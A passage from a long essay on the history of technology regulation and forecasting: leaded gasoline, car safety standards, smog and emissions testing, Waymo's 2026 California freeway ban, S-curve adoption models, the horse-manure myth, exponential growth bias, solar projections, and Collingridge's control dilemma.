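Justice James McReynolds saw the danger at once. Carroll had earlier agreed to sell whisky to undercover agents but had never delivered it. In his dissent, McReynolds asked whether the police could now arrest such a man whenever he drove towards Detroit.

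### Predictions that came true

McReynolds lost his argument in March 1925, two months before Henderson and Hamilton made theirs. Clark, Henderson, Aub and Hamilton all warned that leaded exhaust could contaminate the streets and slowly poison people, but they were overruled. They spoke mainly of workers and city crowds, however, and nobody studied the loss of intelligence among children in time, although it could have been found. In 1943 the Boston researchers Randolph Byers and Elizabeth Lord followed up 20 children who had apparently recovered from lead poisoning, and all but one were doing badly at school.

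Historians tend to remember the warnings that came true, but some were wrong. In the 1890s, doctors warned that cycling would give women a permanently strained "bicycle face". A government that acted on every such fear would have banned many things. Officials in 1925 had better reasons to take Henderson seriously, because lead was a known poison and he had estimated the dose.

The government could have acted on the warning without banning leaded gasoline. Henderson asked the conference for a pause of six to eight months while independent scientists investigated. He got a pause of roughly that length, but the investigation was too short to detect a slow poison. The committee then asked the government to continue its measurements as more people used the fuel. This would have cost far less than giving up leaded gasoline, but Congress did not fund it.

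## How rules made cars safer and cleaner

Car crashes were easier to notice than lead poisoning, which harmed people slowly and often without their knowledge. American officials counted crash deaths from the start. The table uses FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900-2024* (2026). The 2025 figures are projections from *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates the safety of American cars.

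| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles driven |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1921 | 13,253 | 24.1 |
| 1929 | 29,592 | 15.0 |
| 1940 | 32,914 | 10.9 |
| 1950 | 33,186 | 7.2 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 4.9 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.5 |
| 1972 | 55,600 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 44,599 | 2.1 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2025 | 36,640 | 1.10 |

If the death rate on American roads had stayed at its 1966 level, about 183,000 people would have died in 2025, five times the projected number. Proving that safety rules worked takes more detailed evidence than this long decline, because the rate was already falling before the federal government regulated car design. It fell by about 3.2 per cent a year between 1921 and 1966, and by about 2.7 per cent a year afterwards.

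### From careless drivers to dangerous cars

Safety campaigners in the 1920s blamed jaywalkers and reckless drivers, and for the next three decades most American safety work still tried to change behaviour. States licensed drivers, high schools taught driving, and officials promoted the "three Es" of engineering, education and enforcement. Engineering usually meant better roads. Carmakers supported this approach, which required little of them.

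Hugh DeHaven studied what injured people once a crash had begun. As a trainee pilot in the First World War, he had survived a mid-air collision and blamed his worst injuries on the buckle of his safety belt. In 1942 he published a study of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet, and argued that they lived because something had stopped them gradually. For a person who slows at a steady rate:

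deceleration = speed² ÷ (2 × stopping distance)

A driver travelling at 30 miles per hour who hits a rigid dashboard and stops within 5 centimetres decelerates at about 180 times the acceleration of gravity. If a seat belt and a crumpling car body extend the stop to 60 centimetres, the deceleration falls to about 15 times gravity. DeHaven's group at Cornell University later collected reports of car crashes and found that people thrown out of the car were much more likely to die. Carmakers began fitting stronger door latches in the mid-1950s.

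William Haddon, a physician who studied injuries the way other epidemiologists studied disease, organised these ideas into a framework now called the Haddon matrix. He divided a crash into three phases and looked for ways to reduce harm in each.

| | Before the crash | During the crash | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | Sobriety, eyesight | Wearing a seat belt | General health |
| Vehicle | Brakes, headlights | Collapsible steering column | Fuel tank that does not leak |
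| Surroundings | Road layout, signals | Guard rails | Ambulances, hospitals |

In this framework, a remedy does not have to address the cause of a crash. Drinking may cause a driver to hit a tree, but a collapsible steering column can still save the driver's life. Haddon preferred protection that worked without the driver doing anything, because people forget to fasten seat belts.

Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) brought the case against car design to the public. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and its president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee in March 1966. Later that year Congress unanimously passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, and Haddon became the first head of the agency that enforced it, a forerunner of NHTSA.

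*From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, by the lawyers Mashaw and Harfst, describes the act as an attempt to force new technology on the industry. The agency could set safety standards for every new car, even if meeting them required equipment that carmakers had no plans to develop. The standards had to be practicable, objective and necessary for safety, and cost was a secondary concern. Congress also let the agency oversee recalls of defective cars, but expected little from that power.

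### Counting people who did not die

According to Collision Repair Mag, NHTSA estimates that the technologies covered by its standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. The agency cannot count these people directly, so it works backwards from those who died. Kahane, in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, describes an earlier version of the model. For each device, NHTSA first estimates how much it reduces the risk of death. In simplified form:

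deaths without the device = deaths with it ÷ (1 − reduction in risk)

If seat belts reduce the risk of death by 45 per cent and 1,000 people die while wearing them, about 1,818 would have died without belts, so the belts saved about 818. The earlier study estimated that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, and Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA* attributes more than 330,000 of these to seat belts. Many of those lives depended on laws requiring people to wear belts. Federal standards required belts in new cars by 1968, but no state required people to wear them until New York did in 1984, according to ABC 17 News.

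Carmakers would have installed some safety equipment without rules, so the standards account for only part of the total lives saved. In *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) attribute 63 per cent of the benefits to the standards and the rest to voluntary action, based on when NHTSA researched and issued each standard. If lives saved divide in the same way, the standards saved about 540,000. This split is a regulator's judgement about its own work, and nobody can observe what carmakers would have done without the law.

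The benefits would exceed the costs even if the estimate of the benefits were much too high. Simons and colleagues put the cost of the equipment and the extra fuel to carry it at about $1 trillion over 52 years, in 2019 dollars. They value the benefits at $17.3 trillion, mostly for added years of life and better quality of life. The benefits are still $3.7 trillion if they include only the measurable losses avoided, such as lost wages, medical care and property damage.

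Better vehicles explain only part of the fall in the death rate. NHTSA estimates that occupants of the average vehicle on the road in 2012 had a 56 per cent lower risk of death than in the late 1950s. That reduction alone would have cut the death rate from 5.2 in 1959 to 2.3. The actual rate in 2012 was 1.1, so other changes must have roughly halved it again. The comparison is rough because the death rate also includes pedestrians. Divided highways, better emergency care and stricter drink-driving laws are likely reasons for the rest of the fall.

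### Do safer cars invite riskier driving?

Researchers can estimate how well a belt protects people by comparing belted and unbelted people in similar crashes. This does not tell them whether drivers who feel protected crash more often. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that they do, and that the extra crashes had cancelled the benefit of the new standards. The two effects combine as follows:

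deaths per mile = crashes per mile × deaths per crash

If new equipment reduces deaths per crash by 20 per cent, a 25 per cent rise in crashes would leave the death rate unchanged.

Peltzman used data from 1947 to 1965 to estimate how road deaths varied with income, drinking, speed and the number of young drivers. He then predicted deaths for 1966 to 1972 as if there had been no safety standards. Actual deaths were about as high as he predicted. His figures also suggested that fewer car occupants and more pedestrians had died than he predicted, as one would expect if drivers had become less careful.

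The prediction depended on less than twenty years of data, and choosing different variables could change it. Injury researcher Leon Robertson objected in 1977 that Peltzman had counted motorcyclists, whom the car standards did not protect, among the people supposedly harmed by careless drivers.

Later researchers had better data. In 2003 the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states as they introduced seat-belt laws at different times. They found that belt use reduced total deaths, with no significant evidence that it increased deaths among people outside the car. But the reduction was much smaller than NHTSA had assumed. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit found more support for Peltzman in NASCAR races, where drivers crashed more often as their cars became safer, though not often enough to cancel the benefit. Racing drivers, however, gain more from taking risks than commuters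 do. The evidence suggests that riskier driving does not cancel all the safety gains on ordinary roads, but NHTSA may still have overestimated the lives saved.

### From standards to recalls

NHTSA's most ambitious standards fared badly in court. Mashaw and Harfst report that the agency lost six of the ten cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978. Judges wanted evidence that new equipment worked in everyday use, but manufacturers could challenge a standard before anyone had to install the equipment. At that point hardly any cars had it, so the agency could not easily get the evidence.

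In 1972 a court struck down most of a rule requiring "passive restraints", such as airbags, which protect people without their having to do anything. The court left in place an alternative, a device that kept a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Safety advocates thought it might save 10,000 lives a year, but drivers hated it. In 1974 Congress banned the device, along with any belt warning that buzzed for more than eight seconds. Airbags did not become mandatory in all new cars until the 1998 model year.

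Courts made recalls much easier. NHTSA generally had to show only that a safety-related part had failed in more than a trivial number of cars, even if nobody had been hurt. In 1974 Congress required carmakers to pay for repairs. The number of vehicles recalled rose from about 15 million in 1966–70 to more than 39 million in 1976–80, but the agency issued few major new standards between 1974 and 1986.

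Mashaw and Harfst conclude that NHTSA adapted to a legal system that distrusted general rules made in advance but readily punished companies for defective products. In their earlier book, *The Struggle for Auto Safety*, they reject the view that industry pressure caused the change. But the two explanations are hard to separate, because companies in the industry, including Chrysler and the tyre maker B.F. Goodrich, brought the lawsuits the agency lost.

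Recalls probably save fewer lives than good standards. In a 2008 federal survey of crashes, the condition of the vehicle was the main problem in only 2.4 per cent of cases, and some of those involved poor maintenance. A standard can protect people whatever causes the crash. McDonald (2009) argues in *Do Auto Recalls Benefit the Public?* that nobody knows whether recalls justify their cost. However, one statistical study that Mashaw and Harfst cite estimates that recalling a model reduces its accidents by about 10 per cent.

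NHTSA began issuing more standards again around 2000, but these mostly required equipment that makers were already fitting to many cars. Such rules can still protect buyers of the cheapest models, who might otherwise wait years for the same equipment. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese says the data do not support the claim that American rulemaking had stalled. But individual standards can take a long time. NHTSA began work on crash rules for electric vehicles in 1991 and issued them in 2010, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation*.

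### Waymo and the California freeways

California used a faster method in November 2026. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

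Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in other states too, but kept serving city streets. It had already paused freeway rides in May over the same problem. In June it filed a federal recall report saying its cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times, and it later resumed freeway rides. The November incidents suggest that the recall did not fully solve the problem. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The department gave no timeline for its review when it announced the ban.

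Overall, Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent, according to Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. That works out to about 185 injury crashes instead of 1,026. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which Haddon led after he left government, found a smaller difference over about 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

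Such comparisons depend on matching the roads and on estimating how many human crashes go unreported. The mileage is also too low to compare deaths reliably, since at the national rate for 2025 human drivers would have had only about three in 271 million miles. And a good average from driving largely on city streets doesn't show that the cars can handle a closed freeway lane. Waymo's cars may be safer than human drivers overall and still have a fault that justified the ban.

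### How Los Angeles traced its smog

Buying a safer car could not protect a driver from smog. In the 1940s Los Angeles began to suffer from a brown haze that stung people's eyes and damaged crops. Officials first blamed a synthetic rubber plant, then refineries and backyard rubbish fires, but controls on factories did not clear the air.

Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology who had been studying the flavour of pineapples, worked out what was happening around 1950. He mixed fuel vapour with nitrogen dioxide, exposed the mixture to light, and produced a gas that irritated eyes, damaged leaves and cracked rubber just as smog did. Car engines emitted both ingredients. The reaction works in three steps:

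1. Sunlight splits nitrogen dioxide into nitric oxide and a single oxygen atom.
2. The oxygen atom joins an ordinary oxygen molecule to form ozone.
3. Nitric oxide would normally destroy the ozone, but the products of unburnt fuel turn it back into nitrogen dioxide, so ozone accumulates.

Scientists at the Stanford Research Institute, working for the oil industry, disputed this explanation. In 1953 a Ford spokesman told a Los Angeles County official that exhaust dispersed quickly and caused no pollution problem. Other laboratories confirmed Haagen-Smit's chemistry during the 1950s.

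Carmakers agreed in 1955 to share their patents on pollution controls. They presented this as cooperation, but it also meant no company could gain an advantage by inventing a better device. In 1964 they told California they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. The state then approved four devices from outside firms, which made controls compulsory for 1966 models, and the carmakers found they could meet that deadline with their own equipment. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest makers and their trade association for conspiring to delay pollution controls. The defendants settled that autumn without admitting guilt, so no court ruled on the accusation.

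### Ninety per cent before anyone knew how

In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress required new cars to emit 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel by the 1975 model year than 1970 models were allowed to, and a similar cut in nitrogen oxides by 1976. No carmaker had equipment that could make these cuts reliably over a car's life. Congress based the target on what public health required. If the worst city air contains ten times the safe level of a pollutant, for example, emissions have to fall by about 90 per cent.

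Safety regulators had to defend each standard in court, but Congress had written the emissions limits into law, so carmakers could only ask for more time, which they did repeatedly. The Environmental Protection Agency refused the first request in 1972. A court ordered it to reconsider, and in 1973 the agency granted a year's delay with weaker interim limits. Further delays followed during the oil crisis, and in 1977 Congress postponed the limits again and relaxed the one for nitrogen oxides.

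| Pollutant | Original model year | Model year when the original limit took effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unburnt fuel | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 1976 | 1994 |

Even the interim limits led makers to fit most American 1975 models with a catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust pipe containing a honeycomb coated with platinum and similar metals. The metals help carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. Converters required unleaded gasoline. Honda's CVCC engine met the original 1975 limits without a converter, which weakened the American makers' claim that the deadline was impossible to meet. Around 1981 makers adopted "three-way" converters, which also break down nitrogen oxides. These work only if the engine gets almost exactly the right mixture of air and fuel, so makers added oxygen sensors and computer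 controls.

### A test that everyone could repeat

The historian Lee Vinsel argues in *Moving Violations* (2019) that regulators could not control the car until experts had agreed on how to measure its effects. A 90 per cent cut in emissions can be measured only if the test specifies how the car is driven, because an engine pollutes differently when it idles, accelerates or cruises. Engineers recorded a typical trip through Los Angeles and turned it into a standard driving cycle of about 7.5 miles. A technician runs the car on rollers, follows the cycle second by second, and collects the exhaust to find the weight of each pollutant emitted per mile.

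With such a test, regulators can set a limit and let makers choose how to meet it. Vinsel sees this as a way for rules to direct invention, contrary to the common view that regulation only holds it back. In 1972, airbags still lacked an accepted test. The court that struck down the passive-restraint rule that year objected that NHTSA had not specified its crash dummy precisely enough for different laboratories to get the same results.

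With a standard test, carmakers also know when their cars' emissions will be measured. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect the test and reduce their emissions only while it lasted. On the road, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had caught the company by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving.

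Despite the delays and the cheating, the air became much cleaner. Carsten Warneke and colleagues found in 2012 that the concentration of fuel vapours and similar compounds in Los Angeles had fallen by a factor of about 50 since 1960, even though drivers were using roughly three times as much fuel. The case for crediting regulation is stronger here than for crash safety. Buyers might pay extra for an airbag, but few would have chosen to pay for a converter, which mostly benefits other people. Los Angeles still exceeds the federal ozone limit on many days, and converters do not reduce carbon dioxide.

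## Why forecasts of technological change go wrong

Congress set its 1975 emissions limits before any carmaker had equipment that could reliably meet them. Even when a technology works, a forecaster has to estimate how fast people will adopt it and at what level adoption will stop.

### A straight line and an S-curve

Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, proposed an equation for how a new technology takes a market from an old one:

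f/(1 − f) = e^(at + b)

- *f* is the new technology's share of the market, as a fraction, and 1 − *f* is the old one's share
- *t* is the time in years
- *a* sets the speed of the change
- *b* sets how far the change has gone when *t* is zero
- *e* is a constant, about 2.718

The left side gives the odds of finding the new technology instead of the old one. At a share of 20 per cent, the odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or one to four. In the model these odds grow by the same percentage every year, so the new technology's share follows an S-shaped curve. The main assumption, explained in *The Automobile Road to Technological Change* (Nakicenovic, 1986), is that once the new technology has won a few per cent of the market, it will follow the curve until it has replaced the old one completely.

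Factory motors provide a test. By Devine's figures, electric motors made up a little under 5 per cent of the capacity for driving American factory machinery in 1899 and 25 per cent in 1909. Rounding the first figure up to 5 per cent gives these odds:

1899: 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053

1909: 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = 0.333

The odds rose 6.33 times in ten years, so *a* is 0.185 and, counting from 1899, *b* is −2.94. If they rise 6.33 times in each of the next two decades, the forecasts are:

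1919: odds of 2.11, and a share of 2.11 ÷ 3.11 = 68 per cent

1929: odds of 13.4, and a share of 13.4 ÷ 14.4 = 93 per cent

A straight line adds 20 percentage points every decade, which gives 45 per cent in 1919 and 65 per cent in 1929. The true shares were just over 50 per cent and nearly 80 per cent. Both times the straight line was too low and the S-curve was too high, but the simpler straight line was much closer in 1919 and slightly closer in 1929.

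The straight-line projection was too low because electrification sped up once power became cheaper. The spread of unit drive, which gives each machine its own motor and so requires more total motor capacity, also inflated the later figures.

The S-curve overshot because the first decade was a poor guide to the next two. Many early buyers had special reasons to switch. Textile mills and printers needed cleanliness and a steady speed, and some factories stood near cheap water power. Other owners had less to gain and still had working steam engines. After 1909 the odds rose only about threefold per decade. A new forecast made in 1919 from the 1909 and 1919 figures would have predicted between 75 and 80 per cent for 1929, which was about right, but half the change had already happened by 1919.

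### Guessing the ceiling

Fisher and Pry's equation has a ceiling of 100 per cent, but many technologies stop short of that. To allow for a lower ceiling, *K*, the forecaster replaces 1 − *f* with *K* − *f*. The table shows the forecasts for factory motors with different values of *K*, all calculated from the same two starting figures.

| Method | 1919 | 1929 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 45% | 65% |
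| S-curve, ceiling of 100% | 68% | 93% |
| S-curve, ceiling of 80% | 60% | 76% |
| S-curve, ceiling of 60% | 51% | 59% |
| Actual share | just over 50% | nearly 80% |

All three S-curves pass exactly through the figures for 1899 and 1909, so those figures cannot show which ceiling is right. Even the 1919 figure would have misled a forecaster, because the curve with a 60 per cent ceiling matched it almost perfectly but missed the 1929 figure by about 20 percentage points.

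More early data would do little to reveal the ceiling, because when *f* is small, *K* − *f* is almost the same as *K*, and growth looks exponential whatever the ceiling. Forecasters can estimate the ceiling only once growth begins to slow. The turning point, where growth is fastest, comes at half the ceiling, so a forecaster who does not know one cannot know the other. Small errors in the early data also change the forecast noticeably. If the share in 1899 was really 4 per cent, the forecast for 1919 rises from 68 to 73 per cent.

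In *The Test of Technological Forecasting Models*, Chen compared several forecasting curves using data on household appliances in Japan. Fisher and Pry's model forecast better when there were many data points and the technology could reach 100 per cent adoption. The Gompertz curve did better when the forecaster could find a suitable ceiling for adoption. In the early years of a technology, forecasters usually have few data points and no suitable ceiling.

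The ceiling on adoption can also move. Knudson (1991), in *Incorporating Technological Change in Diffusion Models*, modelled American farmers' adoption of semi-dwarf wheat, allowing the ceiling to change, the seed to improve and farmers to stop using it. This model fitted the data better than one with a fixed ceiling. But a more flexible model will usually fit past data better, and forecasting with it requires predicting how the ceiling will move.

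### Two waves of cars

Forecasters who count cars instead of market shares have no natural ceiling of 100 per cent, so they have to estimate the ceiling from the data. Marchetti (1983), in *The Automobile in a System Context*, did this for nine countries and forecast 20 years ahead.

American car registrations show how unreliable an estimate of the saturation level can be. An S-curve drawn through the figures for 1900, 1910 and 1920 levels off at about 11 million cars, but Americans had more than twice that number by 1930. A curve drawn through the figures for 1910, 1920 and 1930 levels off at about 25 million. Registrations had passed that level by 1940 and reached 61.7 million in 1960.

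Nakicenovic's explanation is that the car went through two kinds of growth. At first it replaced horse-drawn vehicles. Cars made up 1 per cent of American road vehicles shortly after 1900 and half of them in 1917. By 1930 there were 23 million cars and only about 300,000 non-farm horses and mules. Growth slowed because there were hardly any horses left to replace, and many analysts of the late 1920s and early 1930s concluded that Americans had nearly all the cars they would ever want. Instead a second, slower phase began, in which total road transport grew. Registrations therefore follow one S-curve up to about 1930 and another after it.

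Nakicenovic adds horses and cars together and finds that the total grew by about 4.2 per cent a year from 1850 onwards, with no sharp break around 1930. He acknowledges that the method is rough, because it counts every horse or mule as one vehicle when many wagons needed two or more animals. Production figures avoid that problem and show a similar pattern. Cars accounted for half of the road vehicles made in 1914 and virtually all of them by 1924.

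The Depression and the war also interrupted car sales, and they would have slowed the growth in registrations even if cars had never replaced horses. Both explanations may be partly right. An analyst in 1932 could not have told from the registrations alone whether Americans had enough cars or were too poor to buy more.

### What the curves leave out

Geels objects that a curve showing cars replacing horses omits the electric tram, which came between them in cities. Nakicenovic's comparison covers privately owned vehicles, so it does not show the tram's rise and fall.

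Forecasters have to decide which technologies are competing before they can draw a curve, and that decision is easier in hindsight. In 1895 a forecaster would have had to choose among trams, bicycles and three kinds of car, and the trends of the time favoured the tram.

The curves do often work. Nakicenovic reports that researchers had applied a version that handles several competitors to about a hundred cases, from biology to steelmaking. In American energy use, the shift from wood, wind, water and animal power to coal, oil and other modern sources followed a logistic curve closely for more than 130 years. Individual fuels sometimes left their paths for over two decades and then returned. The curves also help show how long changes take. New fuels and ship engines took about 80 years or more to displace half of what came before, while the car took only a few decades to replace the horse on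 existing roads.

In *Dynamics of energy technologies and global change*, Grübler, Nakicenovic and Victor (1999) argue that the models used to project energy use and pollution treated technology too crudely. For example, the world had been moving from coal to oil to gas, which reduced the carbon released per unit of energy by about 0.3 per cent a year, yet most baseline projections showed little or no such decline. They recommend adding learning curves to the models, which describe how a technology gets cheaper as people make more of it. Models that include both learning curves and uncertainty produce S-shaped growth without the forecaster having to assume it in advance.

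A fit to past data is a much weaker test than a forecast, however. Nakicenovic's 1986 curves fitted more than a century of data on American energy, and they projected that natural gas would become the largest source after the 1980s and that oil would fall to about 30 per cent by the end of the century. But in 2000 oil was still the largest source, at nearly 40 per cent, and gas supplied about a quarter.

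### The horse manure crisis

The most popular story about a failed forecast is probably false. In the story, a writer in The Times of London predicted in 1894 that manure would bury every street in the city nine feet deep in 50 years. Four years later, planners from around the world met in New York to discuss the problem and gave up after three days instead of ten. The story ends with the car eliminating the problem.

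The story became famous through *The Great Horse-Manure Crisis of 1894* (2004), an essay by the historian Stephen Davies for the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market organisation. Davies gave no source for the newspaper forecast or the failed conference. Morris's *From Horse Power to Horsepower* (2007) repeated both and added a prediction by a New Yorker in the 1890s that manure would reach the third-storey windows by 1930.

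Nobody seems to have found the evidence. The Attic of Gallimaufry's *Crisis of 1894* (2020), a sceptical web page, reports that a planning meeting apparently took place, but that nobody has produced its minutes, the newspaper article or any pre-2004 account of the panic. A search of this kind cannot prove that no such article exists, but Rose Wild also wrote in The Times itself that the paper had never run such a headline, according to Bardi's *The Impossible Battle against Fake News* (2018). 99% Invisible's *The Big Crapple* now carries a note that some details in an earlier version were unsubstantiated.

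The manure was real. New York and Brooklyn had between 150,000 and 175,000 horses in 1880, and American Heritage's *Urban Pollution* gives an average of about 22 pounds of manure per horse per day. Even the lower count implies:

150,000 × 22 × 365 ÷ 2,000 = about 600,000 tons a year

Geels puts New York's horse manure at more than 150,000 tons a year. 99% Invisible puts it at more than 100,000, although its own figures for horses and manure imply six times that amount. Horses left much of their manure in stables, so a lower figure may be reasonable for the streets alone. In Rochester, New York, health officials calculated in 1900 that the city's 15,000 horses produced enough manure each year to cover an acre to a height of 175 feet and breed 16 billion flies. The officials were describing the existing problem, not predicting that manure would bury the city.

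City governments had begun to deal with the manure before cars were common. In the 1890s George Waring reorganised New York's street cleaning, and other cities copied the reforms. Electric trams replaced thousands of horses. Cars first outnumbered horses in New York's traffic counts in 1912. Davies concludes that people solve such problems when governments leave them free to respond to prices. Prices did encourage people to replace horses, but public street cleaning and trams running under city permits also helped.

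Historians can document other forecasts from the time, and the errors in these are more instructive. One magazine writer doubted that cars would spread because Americans were "a horse-loving nation". Others expected cars to make cities clean and quiet. Scientific American described the motor vehicle as "always noiseless or nearly so" and expected enormous benefits to public health. In 1908 Harold Bolce calculated that horses cost New York about $100 million a year, partly by attributing 20,000 deaths to diseases carried in dust.

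These optimists were right that cars would remove the manure and the flies, but they assumed traffic would otherwise stay the same. Morris thinks a horse very likely did more environmental damage per mile than a modern car does, but cars may do more damage in total because people now travel so much more.

### Guessing at exponential growth

Some forecasts go wrong because people underestimate exponential growth. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an invented pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to predict its value five years later. The index was multiplying by about 2.7 each year, so the answer was roughly 22,000. In experiments of this kind, two-thirds of the participants commonly gave an answer below a tenth of the correct one. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help.

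Wagenaar and Sagaria found that people behaved as if they had noticed the growth but greatly underestimated its rate. If a series really follows e^(bx), people continue it as if the exponent were *βbx*, where *β* is typically below 0.2. For the pollution index, a *β* of 0.2 means multiplying by 1.22 each year instead of 2.7:

148 × 1.22⁵ = about 400

Later experiments tested possible remedies. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) found that longer series did not help. Inverting the figures worked better. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, people made considerably smaller errors when the numbers fell instead of rising, and about a quarter of those who worked with numbers got the right answer. A forecaster could, for example, count households per car instead of cars. The American figure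 had fallen to three by 1920, which makes it obvious that growth could not continue at the same rate for long.

Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends on scatterplots by pointing or by giving a number. They extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the points were scattered around the curve, as real data usually are. They did better with a logarithmic scale, on which exponential growth appears as a straight line.

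In *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman looked for the same bias in household finances. They used American surveys from 1977 and 1983 that asked people to imagine buying $1,000 of furniture and repaying the dealer in twelve monthly instalments. People had to estimate the total they would repay and then the interest rate it implied. When the implied rate was 50 per cent, the typical answer was about 30 percentage points too low.

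At 50 per cent, the instalments on the $1,000 loan come to about $1,290. Dividing the extra $290 by $1,000 gives 29 per cent, which is too low because the borrower repays part of the loan every month and so owes the full $1,000 only at the start. The question therefore tests more than a person's sense of exponential growth. Even so, *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) found that people who made larger errors borrowed more and saved less, after allowing for many other differences between households.

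Forecasters should not always expect exponential growth. If American car registrations had multiplied as fast in the 1920s as in the 1910s, there would have been 143 million cars in 1930, more than one for every person in the country. People who expect growth to slow may have learned this from experience, because growth outside the laboratory usually does slow, but their forecasts are wrong when they expect the slowdown too soon.

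### Solar power

Energy officials made that mistake with solar power for more than a decade. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity. The International Energy Agency, which advises mostly rich governments on energy, projected 244 gigawatts by 2030, but the world reached that level in 2016. Greenpeace projected 921 gigawatts by 2030, and the world passed that in 2022. In 2024 alone, the world added nearly twice the total capacity the agency had projected for 2030. Capacity was about 1,860 gigawatts at the end of that year and passed 2,000 in 2025.

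The agency's projection implied average additions of about 10 gigawatts a year:

(244 − 23) ÷ 21 = 10.5 gigawatts a year

In later reports the agency raised the starting point but often still projected roughly level annual additions. It has a reasonable defence, because its main projections described what would happen under particular government policies and it did not present them as predictions. Germany, China and other countries then did more to support solar power than those policies required. But policy explains only part of the error. Solar panels have tended to get about a fifth cheaper each time total production doubles, so subsidies also lowered the price for later buyers. A model with the learning curves that Grübler and colleagues recommended in 1999 could have included this effect.

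Officials have also overestimated growth. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 nuclear reactors by 2000, but it had 104. Nuclear power had been growing fast from a small base, just as solar power was in 2009. But reactors became more expensive as companies built more of them, while solar panels became cheaper.

Solar growth will also have to slow. Capacity grew about 81-fold between 2009 and 2024. If it did so again by 2039, solar panels would generate several times as much electricity as the whole world used in 2024. How far solar can grow depends on how cheaply people can store power for the night and how much more they can run on electricity, and forecasters can learn little about either from past growth.

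### Ogburn and the cotton picker

A forecaster who correctly predicts how many people will buy a new technology may still not know how it will change society. William Ogburn, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, tried to predict such effects in the 1930s. He had earlier coined the term "cultural lag" for the delay between a new technology and the changes in law and custom that it calls for. He thought governments could use this delay to prepare if it was long enough.

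Ogburn directed the research for *Recent Social Trends*, a 1933 report commissioned by President Hoover. In one chapter, he and S. C. Gilfillan listed 150 social effects of radio. Such a list can make people think more broadly, but it is hard to check because, without dates or sizes, almost any effect can count as a successful prediction. A government also could not have prepared for all 150.

*Technological Trends and National Policy*, published in 1937 by a federal committee under Ogburn, was more selective. The committee chose 13 inventions that already existed in some form and seemed likely to matter soon. Television, plastics, air conditioning, synthetic rubber and artificial fibres all became major industries within a few decades. Prefabricated houses and aircraft that could take off steeply spread much less than enthusiasts hoped, and growing crops in trays of water remained a small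 business.

Critics later pointed out that the report had missed nuclear energy, antibiotics, radar, jet engines and the computer. Some of these omissions are easy to excuse, because physicists discovered nuclear fission more than a year after the report came out and governments were keeping radar secret. But the omissions also show the limits of Ogburn's method, which worked best for inventions that people could already see.

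The mechanical cotton picker was Ogburn's best example. The committee warned that it could put large numbers of southern farm workers, many of them Black, out of work and drive them to the cities. Machines picked less than a tenth of American cotton in 1950 and nearly all of it by the end of the 1960s. Millions of people left the rural South in those decades.

The forecast correctly predicted the machine and the migration, but it may have been wrong about how they were connected. In 1986 the economists Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev attributed most of the decline in hand picking to higher wages outside farming. They argued that many workers left for better jobs, and that growers bought machines because they could no longer find enough pickers.

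## Whether a transition can be steered, and when

Ogburn hoped that governments could prepare during the years between an invention and its social effects. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, was less hopeful. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that people who try to steer a technology usually know too little at first, and by the time they know more, they can no longer do enough to change its course.

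### The control dilemma

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, restates Collingridge's argument in logical form. Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and be able to change the technology.
2. Early on, people can change the technology but cannot predict its effects.
3. Later, they can see the effects, but so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.
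4. So at no stage do they both know enough and have enough control.

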